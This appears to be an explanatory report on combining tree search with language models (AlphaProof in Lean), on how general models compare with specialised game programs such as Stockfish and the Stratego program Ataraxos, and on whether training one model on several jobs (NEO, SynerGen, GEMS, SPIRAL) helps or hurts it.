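Researchers can add an explicit search tree to a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, in which each move is a step of reasoning and P in the selection formula is the probability that the model writes that step. The search extends a promising line, completes the solution, evaluates it and passes the result back up the tree.

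DeepSeek also tried tree search, without success. According to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), DeepSeek's report highlights how hard it was to keep improving a model this way. The 2026 paper adds that training with tree search may still bring only modest gains over methods like the one DeepSeek used for R1.

One obstacle is the size of the tree. Two chess moves in a row give roughly 1,000 possibilities, whereas two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10 billion. Searching over whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens reduces the number of branches, but developers then have to decide where a step begins and ends. They have tried branching at random, after a fixed number of tokens, or where the model is least certain. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) argues that all three methods explore too narrow a range of ideas, and reports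 better results from a method that looks for branches with different meanings.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* identifies a related fault in the formula itself. In chess, each branch is a different move, but in a language model two branches may express the same idea in different words. Suppose the search has tried "Let x be the number of apples" six times, and the branch has the same numbers as move C in the earlier example, so its exploration bonus has dropped to 0.179. A new branch that begins "Call the number of apples x" has the same P but no visits, so its bonus is 1.25. The search will try it next and gain almost no new information. The paper proposes replacing the visit count with a learned estimate of how thoroughly the search has explored an idea, so that trying one wording also counts towards similar ones.

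Estimating the value Q is a further problem, because a person or program has to judge whether an unfinished argument is promising. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, links the usefulness of tree search to how reliably its results can be verified. It covers the use of tree search both to improve the answer a model is working on and to produce good solutions for later training. Poor judgments can harm both uses, and in training the mistakes pass into the model's weights.

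### AlphaProof, where tree search worked

Formal mathematics removes much of this uncertainty. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or program proves a theorem by applying tactics, small commands that each advance the argument. Lean carries out each tactic, shows what remains to be proved, and accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. It can therefore serve the same purpose in a search for proofs as the rules do in chess.

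Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a method closely modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), an earlier system, Hypertree Proof Search, had adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs, and AlphaProof extended this approach with an AlphaZero-style value network.

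AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion weights. It reads what remains to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof that needs five more tactics has a value of −5. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the search samples some from the network and draws more along the paths that look important.

A proof can also split into cases. Within a case, the search needs only one tactic that works at each step, but it has to prove every case, so the tree treats a choice of tactics differently from a split into cases. If one case needs three more tactics and another needs five, AlphaProof uses the longer branch and gives the position a value of −5, rather than adding the two lengths to get −8.

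Like DeepSeek's model, AlphaProof began with human material. It pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed a large supply of problems. A chess program can reach new positions by playing against itself from the starting position, but a theorem prover has no opponent and no single theorem that leads to the rest of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million problems in Lean. Many of the translations could be wrong without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

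AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. As with the game programs, training reduced the amount of search needed. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

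Searching for longer also raised the share of Olympiad problems solved, by over 10 percentage points when the compute per problem went from two chip-minutes to 12 chip-hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again. This added another 15 percentage points but could take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

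At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry, and together they earned a score equivalent to a silver medal. The systems took days, far longer than the human contestants were allowed.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by combining tree search in Lean with reasoning in ordinary language. The system proposes lemmas, smaller results that would help prove the main one, then translates them into Lean and searches for their proofs. Lean checks every step, so a bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot put an invalid step into the finished proof. This safeguard applies only to what can be written in Lean, which excludes most questions people ask a chatbot.

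## How well do general models play games compared with specialised programs?

A chatbot usually plays chess by reading the position as text, reasoning in writing and naming a move, without a search tree like AlphaZero's. Specialised programs still play better than general models at classic board and card games where strong programs exist, but nobody has published a good measure of the gap. Researchers mostly test general models against one another, which doesn't show how the best of them would do against a program like Stockfish.

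### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, run a platform called Game Arena on which language models play each other. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games and gives results for leading models as of February 2026. The models could not use any tools, including chess programs such as Stockfish, and had no extra training for the games.

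In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, supplied the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that chose an illegal move was told only that the move was illegal, and it had to try again. After four failed attempts, it lost the game.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished well ahead, with ratings of 1,325 and 1,297 on a scale that puts the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero. OpenAI's o3 was rated 1,009, GPT-5.2 was rated 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. Leaving the king in check was a common error.

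Most of these errors came late in the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had Stockfish evaluate the positions, and found that strong and weak models performed about equally well in the opening but differed more in the middle of the game. They suggest that the models had partly memorised standard openings. When the researchers started games from 20 different two-move openings, the models' ranking hardly changed.

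Poker adds hidden cards and much more luck. The models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. To reduce the effect of luck, they played each sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands. After every hand, both players saw each other's private cards, even if one had folded, which reveals far more than ordinary poker. A model that chose two illegal actions in a row had to check or fold.

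The score is the average number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won 46.6, o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Reckless opening bets alone can't explain that loss, because GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act and GPT-5.2 raised with 92%. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put Gemini 3 Pro and Flash at the top of every ranking, but in these poker results Flash came sixth of ten and Pro eighth, with a negative score.

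Werewolf is a game of conversation and deception. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day, the surviving players argue about who the werewolves are and vote to expel someone. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone.

Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of games when Gemini 3 Pro Preview controlled all eight players. The Seer could announce its role and have the Doctor protect it every night. Several rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, cut the villagers' win rate to 57%. Since a model's results still depended on its role, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared models in the same role and gave the most weight to the roles that best separated them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5 mini last.

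### Ten games and 39 models

A larger evaluation followed in November, when *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI across ten games. It calculated Elo ratings from all the results at once instead of updating them after each game.

Playing every pair equally often would waste money on lopsided contests. The scheduling software therefore estimates its confidence q that it knows which of two models is stronger, from 0.5 (no idea) to 1. Above 0.95, it reduces the planned number of games T to

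(1 − x³) × T, rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05.

In chess, T is 20 games with each model moving first. If q is 0.98, x is 0.6 and the target falls to 15. If q is 0.99, the target is 9.

This cut the total from 384,200 matches to 147,015, and the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. A counting error made the software stop too early in the two team games, but the proportion saved in the other eight was almost the same. Plomecka and colleagues also tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played 40 games. It needed 24% of the games and found the same top five every time.

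These were the two highest-rated models in each game:

| Game | What the players do | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Standard chess | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,648) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (1,459) |
| Checkers | Standard checkers | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,375) | GPT-6 Astra (1,328) |
| Four in a Row | Drop counters to make a line of four | Gemini 4 Carbon (995) | Gemini 4 Argon (908) |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines to complete squares | Claude Fable 5.2 (907) | GPT-6 Astra (716) |
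| Lines of Action | Bring all one's pieces into one group | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,274) | Claude Fable 5.2 (1,117) |
| Poker | Two-player no-limit hold'em | GPT-6 Astra (439) | GPT-5.6 Sol (417) |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones | Gemini 3.8 Flash (544) | Gemini 4 Carbon (515) |
| Bargaining | Divide items whose value to the other player is secret | Gemini 4 Carbon (317) | GPT-5.5 (274) |
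| Word Association | Give and interpret one-word clues, in teams | Gemini 4 Carbon (706) | Gemini 4 Argon (597) |
| Coin Game | Collect the right coins with a silent teammate | GPT-5.5 (514) | Gemini 4 Carbon (506) |

Each game has its own scale, with its weakest model at zero, so the ratings can't be compared between rows. The poker ratings cover only 28 models and leave out Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, which came first, second and third overall.

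The overall ranking gives every game the same total weight, so poker, with almost 30,000 matches, doesn't count for more than chess, with fewer than 9,000. Gemini 4 Carbon has 424 points, Gemini 4 Argon 361, Claude Fable 5.2 356 and GPT-6 Astra 313. GPT-6 Luna is last, with 78.

A model's overall rating doesn't show how well it plays each game. Gemini 4 Carbon came last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, although it wrote more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model in that game. It may have kept running out of time or space before giving a legal move, but this is a guess.

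Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are similarly uneven. Their overall ratings were nearly equal in the first round of the evaluation. In direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. But it lost all eight of their chess games, and Sol also won at poker, by 118 matches to 82. Being good at one board game evidently doesn't make a model good at another. Each model wrote more reasoning per turn in most of the games it won, so some of the difference may come from the amount of reasoning.

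A model's rating also depends on its harness, the software around it. During the year, Plomecka and colleagues re-tested eight models with an updated harness, and all eight gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147. Among 15 models that kept their old harness, no rating moved by more than 27 points. A better harness can therefore improve results as much as a newer model can.

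### Puzzle games without instructions

Language models are trained on many books and web pages about chess and poker. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses small puzzle games that the model should not have seen. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model solved half the games.

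The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, as revised in April 2026, gives the best score at the March launch as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got 62.7% on the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text a model has in front of it). In a long game, the software has to decide what to keep from earlier moves.

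The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models. The 99.9% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's software. Both results are real, and either is a very large rise from 0.50% within six months. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, meaning the test has little left to measure. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across almost all intellectual work. The scores are of little use for comparing Astra with specialised programs, because the test compares it with people new to the games.

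### Video games played from the screen

DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent built on Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It follows instructions such as finding an object or gathering materials. In DeepMind's tests on games it had not trained on, it completed more tasks than the first version of SIMA.

Completing a requested task is quite different from playing a whole game well. MuZero, DeepMind's earlier specialised program, set its Atari records by practising each game separately to maximise its score. SIMA 2 is meant to be competent at games it has never practised. The two have no common score, so it isn't possible to say how far apart they are.

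### A specialised program masters Stratego

Specialised programs have also kept improving. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. An earlier industrial project spent millions of dollars on computing without surpassing the best human players.

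*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

Hidden information makes AlphaZero's method unreliable. A chess move's value depends on the position it leads to, but in Stratego it also depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. Advancing a weak piece as a bluff works only if the player sometimes advances a strong one in the same way. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent learns to attack and bluffing stops working. Two copies of a program that train against each other can keep adapting to each other's habits in a cycle without getting better.

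Ataraxos avoids this by adjusting the size of its training steps together with a penalty, called regularisation, that keeps its choices from becoming too extreme. Both start large and shrink as training goes on. Keeping them in proportion damps the cycles, and reducing them lets the program keep improving.

After self-play, a second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Training it is easy because every practice game records the true pieces. During a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves in each, and averages the results.

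Suppose Ataraxos is evaluating an attack on an unknown piece, and its second network assigns a 70% probability to the piece being weak. Attacking gives a 0.65 chance of winning if the piece is weak and 0.40 if it is strong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.575. If waiting gives a 0.55 chance, Ataraxos makes the attack more likely but may still wait. Strong Stratego play has to be partly random, so the program picks moves according to a set of probabilities instead of always taking the one with the highest average.

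The match against Niemeijer is good evidence. He could study Ataraxos's play over three weeks, knew it would not adapt to his, and earned an extra $100 for each win. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been 17 in 65,536, or about 0.03%. This assumes the games were independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer was changing his approach. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

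Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build programs for three other games. One beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. Another set new records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and the third beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game. All are called Ataraxos, but each has its own weights.

### Where specialised programs lead

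There is strong evidence that Stockfish plays chess better than general models, but only weak evidence of how much better. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played models against several levels of Stockfish to estimate their strength on an external rating scale, but published only ratings relative to the weakest model. Plomecka and colleagues included no specialised program among their 39 players. The closest available comparison is MAV, the transformer that DeepMind trained on billions of chess positions, which was rated 551 points below full-strength Stockfish when playing without search. A general model that still had trouble finding legal moves in February is unlikely to be closer to Stockfish than that.

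The best models have improved quickly since then. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 433 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had been almost level with the leader in February. A lead of that size means an expected score of 0.92 per game. But the lead is over another language model, and it is unknown how far Carbon still trails Stockfish. Carbon also costs about 16 cents a move, or almost $7 for its side of a typical game, while Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary computer.

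Mathematical proofs establish how perfect play ends in checkers and Four in a Row. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that perfect play from the starting position in checkers leads to a draw, so a program that follows their solution never loses. In 1988, Victor Allis showed that the first player in Four in a Row can always force a win. If a general model and a perfect program each moved first once, the model could at best win one game and lose one. Two perfect players would always split their games this way and have equal ratings. The models' ratings ranged over almost 1,000 points, so nearly all of them must make mistakes.

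The specialised program Libratus had beaten top professionals at two-player no-limit poker by 2018. Neither of the Game Arena evaluations included Libratus or a similar program, and it is not known how GPT-6 Astra would do against it. A player close to perfect would not lose money to anyone over a long match in which seats and cards are swapped. Four of the ten models in the February results lost between 10 and 95 big blinds per 100 hands, so at least those four were well short of perfect play.

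For Stratego, the evidence that specialised programs lead comes from Ataraxos's results against people, because Plomecka and colleagues did not include the game and Sokota and colleagues did not test a language model. A general model would have to play better than the most successful human player to come close to Ataraxos.

Specialised programs are harder to build for games that depend on conversation. A chess engine can't invent a one-word clue or persuade suspicious players that it is innocent, and a self-play program needs a fast simulator of the game, which is hard to build when the moves are sentences. General models can play Werewolf and Word Association straight away, but Game Arena's evaluations of these two games included no specialised program for comparison. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary language. Cicero, the program that reached human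 level at it in 2022, combined a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning.

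## Does training one model on several of these jobs help or hurt it?

Training one model on several jobs can have three effects. In **positive transfer**, training on one job makes the model better at another. For example, a model that learns from people's searches for marathon advice may get better at recommending running podcasts. In **interference**, a model trained on two jobs together does one of them worse than if it had trained on that job alone. In **forgetting**, later training makes the model worse at something it could already do.

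Researchers can detect transfer or interference by training one model on both jobs and comparing it with models of the same design trained on each job separately. If every model gets a million examples, the joint model gets only half a million for each job and may do worse because it has had less training on each. If it gets a million for each job, it uses twice as much computation as each separate model. Many published results instead compare a new joint model with older specialised systems that also differ in design, size and data.

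### Gato and its 604 tasks

In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks. The same weights played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind turned words, images, button presses and the robot's movements into sequences that one network could process. Gato learned the games and robot tasks by predicting the next action in recordings, which came mostly from specialised programs.

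Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, and at least the average human score on 23 Atari games. It was much weaker at conversation, and when someone asked it for a poem, it replied that it didn't know exactly what to write.

Gato showed that one network could learn all these skills, but not that the skills helped each other. DeepMind also trained a network of the same size on 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44 of them. Interference between tasks may explain some of Gato's lower score, but Atari was only a small part of Gato's training, so it had also had less practice at those games.

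DeepMind tested transfer more directly by holding back four tasks and later training the network on a few demonstrations of each. Two of the tasks, swinging up a pole and assembling an object with a simulated arm, involved no images. Networks trained on all the other data did best at both. Training on text and pictures alone didn't help with the pole task, and at assembly it led to worse results than starting from random weights. It did help with collecting apples in a realistic-looking maze, where the network had to interpret images. In the Atari game Boxing, networks that started from random weights did better than any with earlier training, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the other data.

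### One model for Spotify's catalogue

Spotify's NEO combines jobs that have much more in common. In *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*, De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-0.6B, an openly available language model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it on a catalogue of more than 10 million items, including podcasts, audiobooks and musical artists. NEO recommends items, finds them from a typed request, explains its recommendations and describes a listener's tastes, all without calling a search engine.

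NEO represents items with semantic IDs, as YouTube's PLUM does, but it can also mix these IDs with ordinary sentences, so one response can recommend an episode and explain why. The prompt specifies the task and the type of item. When De Nadai and colleagues changed only the item type in the prompt, all 30 of NEO's candidate answers switched to the new type.

NEO's training had three stages. The first built the item IDs, which added 7,168 tokens to the model's vocabulary. The second linked these tokens to language by having the model turn IDs into descriptions, descriptions into IDs, and IDs into item types. The third trained the model on its four jobs, using 10 million examples.

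The researchers also trained versions of NEO on single jobs to see whether combining the jobs helped. The table shows the change in the hit rate for the top ten results. The first two columns of figures compare NEO with Spotify's production systems, and the last column is calculated from those two.

| Job | Trained on one job | Trained on all jobs | Effect of combining jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending podcast episodes | +57% | +58% | +0.6% |
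| Recommending podcast series | +20% | +24% | +3.3% |
| Recommending audiobooks | +36% | +46% | +7.4% |
| Search | +45% | +47% | +1.4% |

These are large gains over systems that Spotify had refined for years. In search, the production system put the right item in its top ten 45% of the time, so a 47% improvement raises that to about 66%. But the single-job versions achieved most of the same gain, so most of it came from the new design rather than from combining the jobs.

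De Nadai and colleagues call the benefit of combining jobs small but consistent. It is less consistent in the top 30 results. There, combining jobs raised the gain over the production system from 6% to 14% for audiobooks, left it unchanged for podcast series and search, and lowered it from 41% to 40% for episodes, though that drop could be mostly rounding. The audiobook result is the best evidence that training on one job helps with another. The jobs clearly didn't interfere with each other much.

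Pre-training on language made a far bigger difference. When the researchers started from random weights, the hit rate fell by 44%. PLUM, by contrast, gained little from Gemini's weights once it had gone through continued pre-training on YouTube's data. Much of the difference is probably due to PLUM's far larger dataset, which let it learn patterns that NEO had to get from elsewhere. NEO's jobs also rely more on language. Its search results improved by 185% for queries that people had needed to rephrase, but by only 21% for queries that worked the first time.

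All these tests used records of past listening, so they can't show how people would respond to NEO's choices. When the researchers simulated new listeners by removing their history, NEO's hit rate for episodes was 48% lower than the production system's. The production system had features designed for such listeners, who make up about 2% of Spotify's data.

### How NEO avoided forgetting, at least at first

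De Nadai and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the model its new item tokens. One was continued pre-training, the approach PLUM uses. The other froze the original weights and trained only the new ones, which represent item tokens in the input and score them as possible outputs.

They then gave both versions MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original model and the version with frozen weights each scored 0.46, but the version that had gone through continued pre-training scored 0.03.

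Continued pre-training can change every weight in the network, including those the model uses to answer questions about history or chemistry. If the new data consists mostly of item tokens, a change that improves predictions of those tokens lowers the training penalty even if it ruins the model's answers about history, and nothing in the data corrects the damage.

This can't happen when the original weights are frozen. An ordinary English question contains no item tokens, so it passes through the same weights as before. NEO's software also blocks item tokens from appearing in the middle of ordinary text. Training can still give the new tokens meaning by adjusting their embeddings until the existing layers can use them. A token shared by many comedy podcasts might end up with an embedding similar to those of words about comedy.

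The 0.03 score probably reflects a failure to answer in the expected form rather than the loss of nearly all the model's knowledge, because guessing among the four options for each question would score about 0.25. The model may still hold facts that it can no longer express. Forgetting how to follow instructions would be just as serious for NEO, which takes its jobs from written instructions.

Protecting the language ability did not reduce recommendation quality. The version that used continued pre-training had a hit rate 3% lower than NEO's. Skipping the second stage lowered the hit rate by 6%, and merging the second and third stages lowered it by 8%.

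However, the 0.46 comes from the end of the second stage. In the third, De Nadai and colleagues unfroze all the weights and trained them on the 10 million examples, and they report no general-knowledge score after that. The finished model could still write fluently, but when they used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well its explanations matched the listener's history, the explanations scored 4.16 out of 5 for artists and only 2.79 for episodes.

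The 0.03 also came from a model with 0.6 billion weights. PLUM, with about 4.2 billion, could still write sensible text after continued pre-training, but it trained on different data too, so it isn't clear whether its size or its data preserved that ability.

### Conflict between search and recommendation

Search and recommendation use the same catalogue and many of the same records, but they can require different results for the same person. If a jazz listener searches for nursery rhymes for a child's party, the search engine should return nursery rhymes, but the listener's feed should probably stay with jazz. A model trained on both jobs has to learn when to give the current request more weight than years of listening history.

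In *SynerGen*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) report that earlier joint models often improved at one job by getting worse at the other. Their model, built at Amazon, marks the job with a special token, which is meant to reduce this conflict. For a feed, the model gets the person's history with the queries removed. For search, it gets the query and has to predict the item the person chose. A separate language model with frozen weights supplies information about the meaning of queries and products.

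They tested SynerGen on e-book data with artificial queries. For each test, the model had to pick the right book from 100, and the table shows how often it ranked that book first:

| Model | Recommendation | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with no search data | 24.8% | not applicable |
| Best search-only model | not applicable | 40.5% |
| UnifiedSSR, an earlier joint model | 20.1% | 36.6% |
| UniSAR, another earlier joint model | 30.1% | 53.4% |
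| SynerGen | 31.4% | 63.4% |

UnifiedSSR did worse than the specialised models at both search and recommendation, but UniSAR and SynerGen did better at both. Joint training therefore doesn't always produce a worse model. The joint models differ from the specialised ones in design as well as in the jobs they do, and Gao and colleagues did not train SynerGen on search or recommendation alone, so their results can't show how much each job helped the other.

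Finding items and ranking them competed slightly when one model did both. In a test on a much larger set of Amazon shopping records, the researchers removed the part of the training that taught ranking. The model then found slightly more of the right products (73.4% instead of 73.0% in its top 300). But when it had to order the products that shoppers had seen, it put the right one first 31.1% of the time instead of 31.6%.

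### Measuring and reducing the conflict

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Search and Recommendation in LLMs via Gradient Multi-Subspace Tuning*, looked for conflict inside the network. For each job, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. Their measure of conflict compares the gradients for search and recommendation:

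ρ = 1 − (g_search · g_rec) / (‖g_search‖ × ‖g_rec‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The value is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has two weights, and training on search would change them by (3, 4) while training on recommendation would change them by (3, −4). Both lists have length 5, so ρ = 1 − (9 − 16)/25 = 1.28. Adding the two changes gives (6, 0). The first weight moves in the direction both jobs need, but the second doesn't move, so neither job gets the change it needs there.

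Their method, GEMS, computes three updates for each layer of the network, one from the combined gradient, one from search alone and one from recommendation alone. For each update, it keeps only the directions in which the gradient is strongest. It then adds the combined update to a weighted average of the other two. A small network adjusts the weights during training so that neither job dominates.

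GEMS is also designed to prevent forgetting. Before training, Zhao and colleagues ran 100,000 Wikipedia articles through the original model and found the directions that accounted for most of each layer's input. GEMS removes any part of an update that lies along these directions. If (1, 0) were the only important direction, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The layer's output would stay the same for inputs along (1, 0) and change little for ordinary text. NEO freezes weights to preserve its language ability, whereas GEMS can change any weight but only in certain directions.

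Zhao and colleagues compared GEMS with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each layer. With a three-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, GEMS reduced their conflict measure by 85% to 88%. Training with LoRA spoiled between 18.9% and 26.2% of the answers that the original model had got right, depending on the job and dataset, compared with between 7.9% and 12.9% for GEMS.

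Some of the other results are hard to trust. Each test had one right item among 100 candidates, so a random order would have a 10% chance of putting it in the top ten. In search on Qilin, a dataset from a social media app, all the earlier methods scored below 10%, and so did GEMS with the Qwen model, at 7.8%. The original Qwen model scored only 1.4%, so the share of spoiled answers for that job may be based on very few cases.

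The results on Amazon products look more plausible, though the queries there are partly artificial. With Flan-T5-base, a smaller language model, GEMS put the right item in the top ten 51.6% of the time for recommendation and 84.6% for search, compared with 25.8% and 46.1% for the best earlier methods. Zhao and colleagues found that joint models often do worse than specialised ones, but GEMS did better. Without a version of GEMS trained on only one job, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on both jobs and how much from a better training method.

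### Learning to reason from simple games

A stronger claim about transfer is that playing games can make a language model better at mathematics. Self-play also gives the model an opponent that improves along with it, which DeepSeek's R1-Zero lacked.

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), each language model used the same weights to play both sides of three games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, each side received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

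Some games favour one side, such as noughts and crosses, where the first player has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

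Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. None of the training games contained questions like these. They also trained some models to imitate games played by a larger language model, for comparison. The average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion weights, were:

| Training | Kuhn poker only | All three games |
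|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's games | 37.4% | 39.7% |
| Self-play | 43.4% | 44.5% |

The model scored 34.0% before this training, so self-play on all three games added 10.5 percentage points. Kuhn poker alone added 9.4 of those points, and the other two games added little more. Imitation also helped, which suggests that the written reasoning in the games was useful even without an improving opponent. Training against fixed opponents worked less well than self-play because the model could learn to exploit their habits.

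One explanation is that playing the games trains habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a player who calls a bet of one chip stands to win three. If the chance of winning is p, the average gain from calling is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is positive when p is greater than 1/4. Liu and colleagues found examples of the models using this kind of calculation, and working through problems case by case, in both poker and mathematics. The examples fit the explanation but don't prove that those habits caused the higher scores.

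The gains also varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 10.1 points and another pre-trained model by 8.0, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which unlike the other two had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0. A pre-trained model may be capable of solving a problem without having learned to work through it at length and finish with a clear answer. Playing games could teach it to do that, but so could many other kinds of training. However, Liu and colleagues report that the games also helped a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 that had already been trained on reasoning problems.

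These tests showed no sign of forgetting. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 47.2% to 57.7% after self-play on Kuhn poker. The model still read and wrote ordinary language as it played, so the training used its language ability, whereas NEO's item tokens were entirely new. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can become excellent at games without getting worse at anything else. Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker are far simpler than chess, and Liu and colleagues used them to teach reasoning rather than to produce an expert player.

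### From small models to frontier models

There is fairly good evidence that small language models can use one set of weights for related jobs without much loss. Careless training can destroy a small model's general abilities, but freezing its original weights protects those abilities while it learns new tokens. The evidence that learning one job improves performance on another is weaker. NEO's gains from combining jobs were mostly slight, and the larger gains from games came mainly in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

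It is unknown how far these findings apply to frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Apart from SynerGen, the language models in these experiments had at most about eight billion weights. SynerGen's largest version had 17 billion, mostly in a table of item embeddings.

A larger network might have less interference because it has more room for separate skills. Consistent with this, Gato's larger versions did better across its tasks than its smaller ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, GEMS did worse with the three-billion-weight Qwen model than with the much smaller Flan-T5 on both jobs and both datasets. A larger model therefore isn't automatically better at combining jobs, though size may not have caused the difference, since the two models also differ in design and pre-training.

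Test scores for finished frontier models also can't show whether combining these jobs helps or hurts. Gemini's good results at chess in Game Arena, for example, could come from chess games in its pre-training data, from general training in reasoning, or from both. To measure transfer, a developer would have to retrain the model without the chess data and compare the two versions on chess and everything else. At frontier scale, a second training run would be very expensive. A cheaper experiment would be to train a finished frontier model to recommend items from a large catalogue, then repeat its tests of knowledge, reasoning and game-playing. That would measure how much the model forgot, but not whether learning all the jobs together from the start would have made it better.

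## Will general models replace specialised systems or call on them as tools?

Even if one model could learn to search, recommend and play games without getting worse at anything, its developer might prefer to keep separate systems for some of those jobs. Some researchers expect general models to absorb specialised systems, while others expect general models to call on them when needed. The best-known arguments on both sides are older than ChatGPT.

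### The bitter lesson

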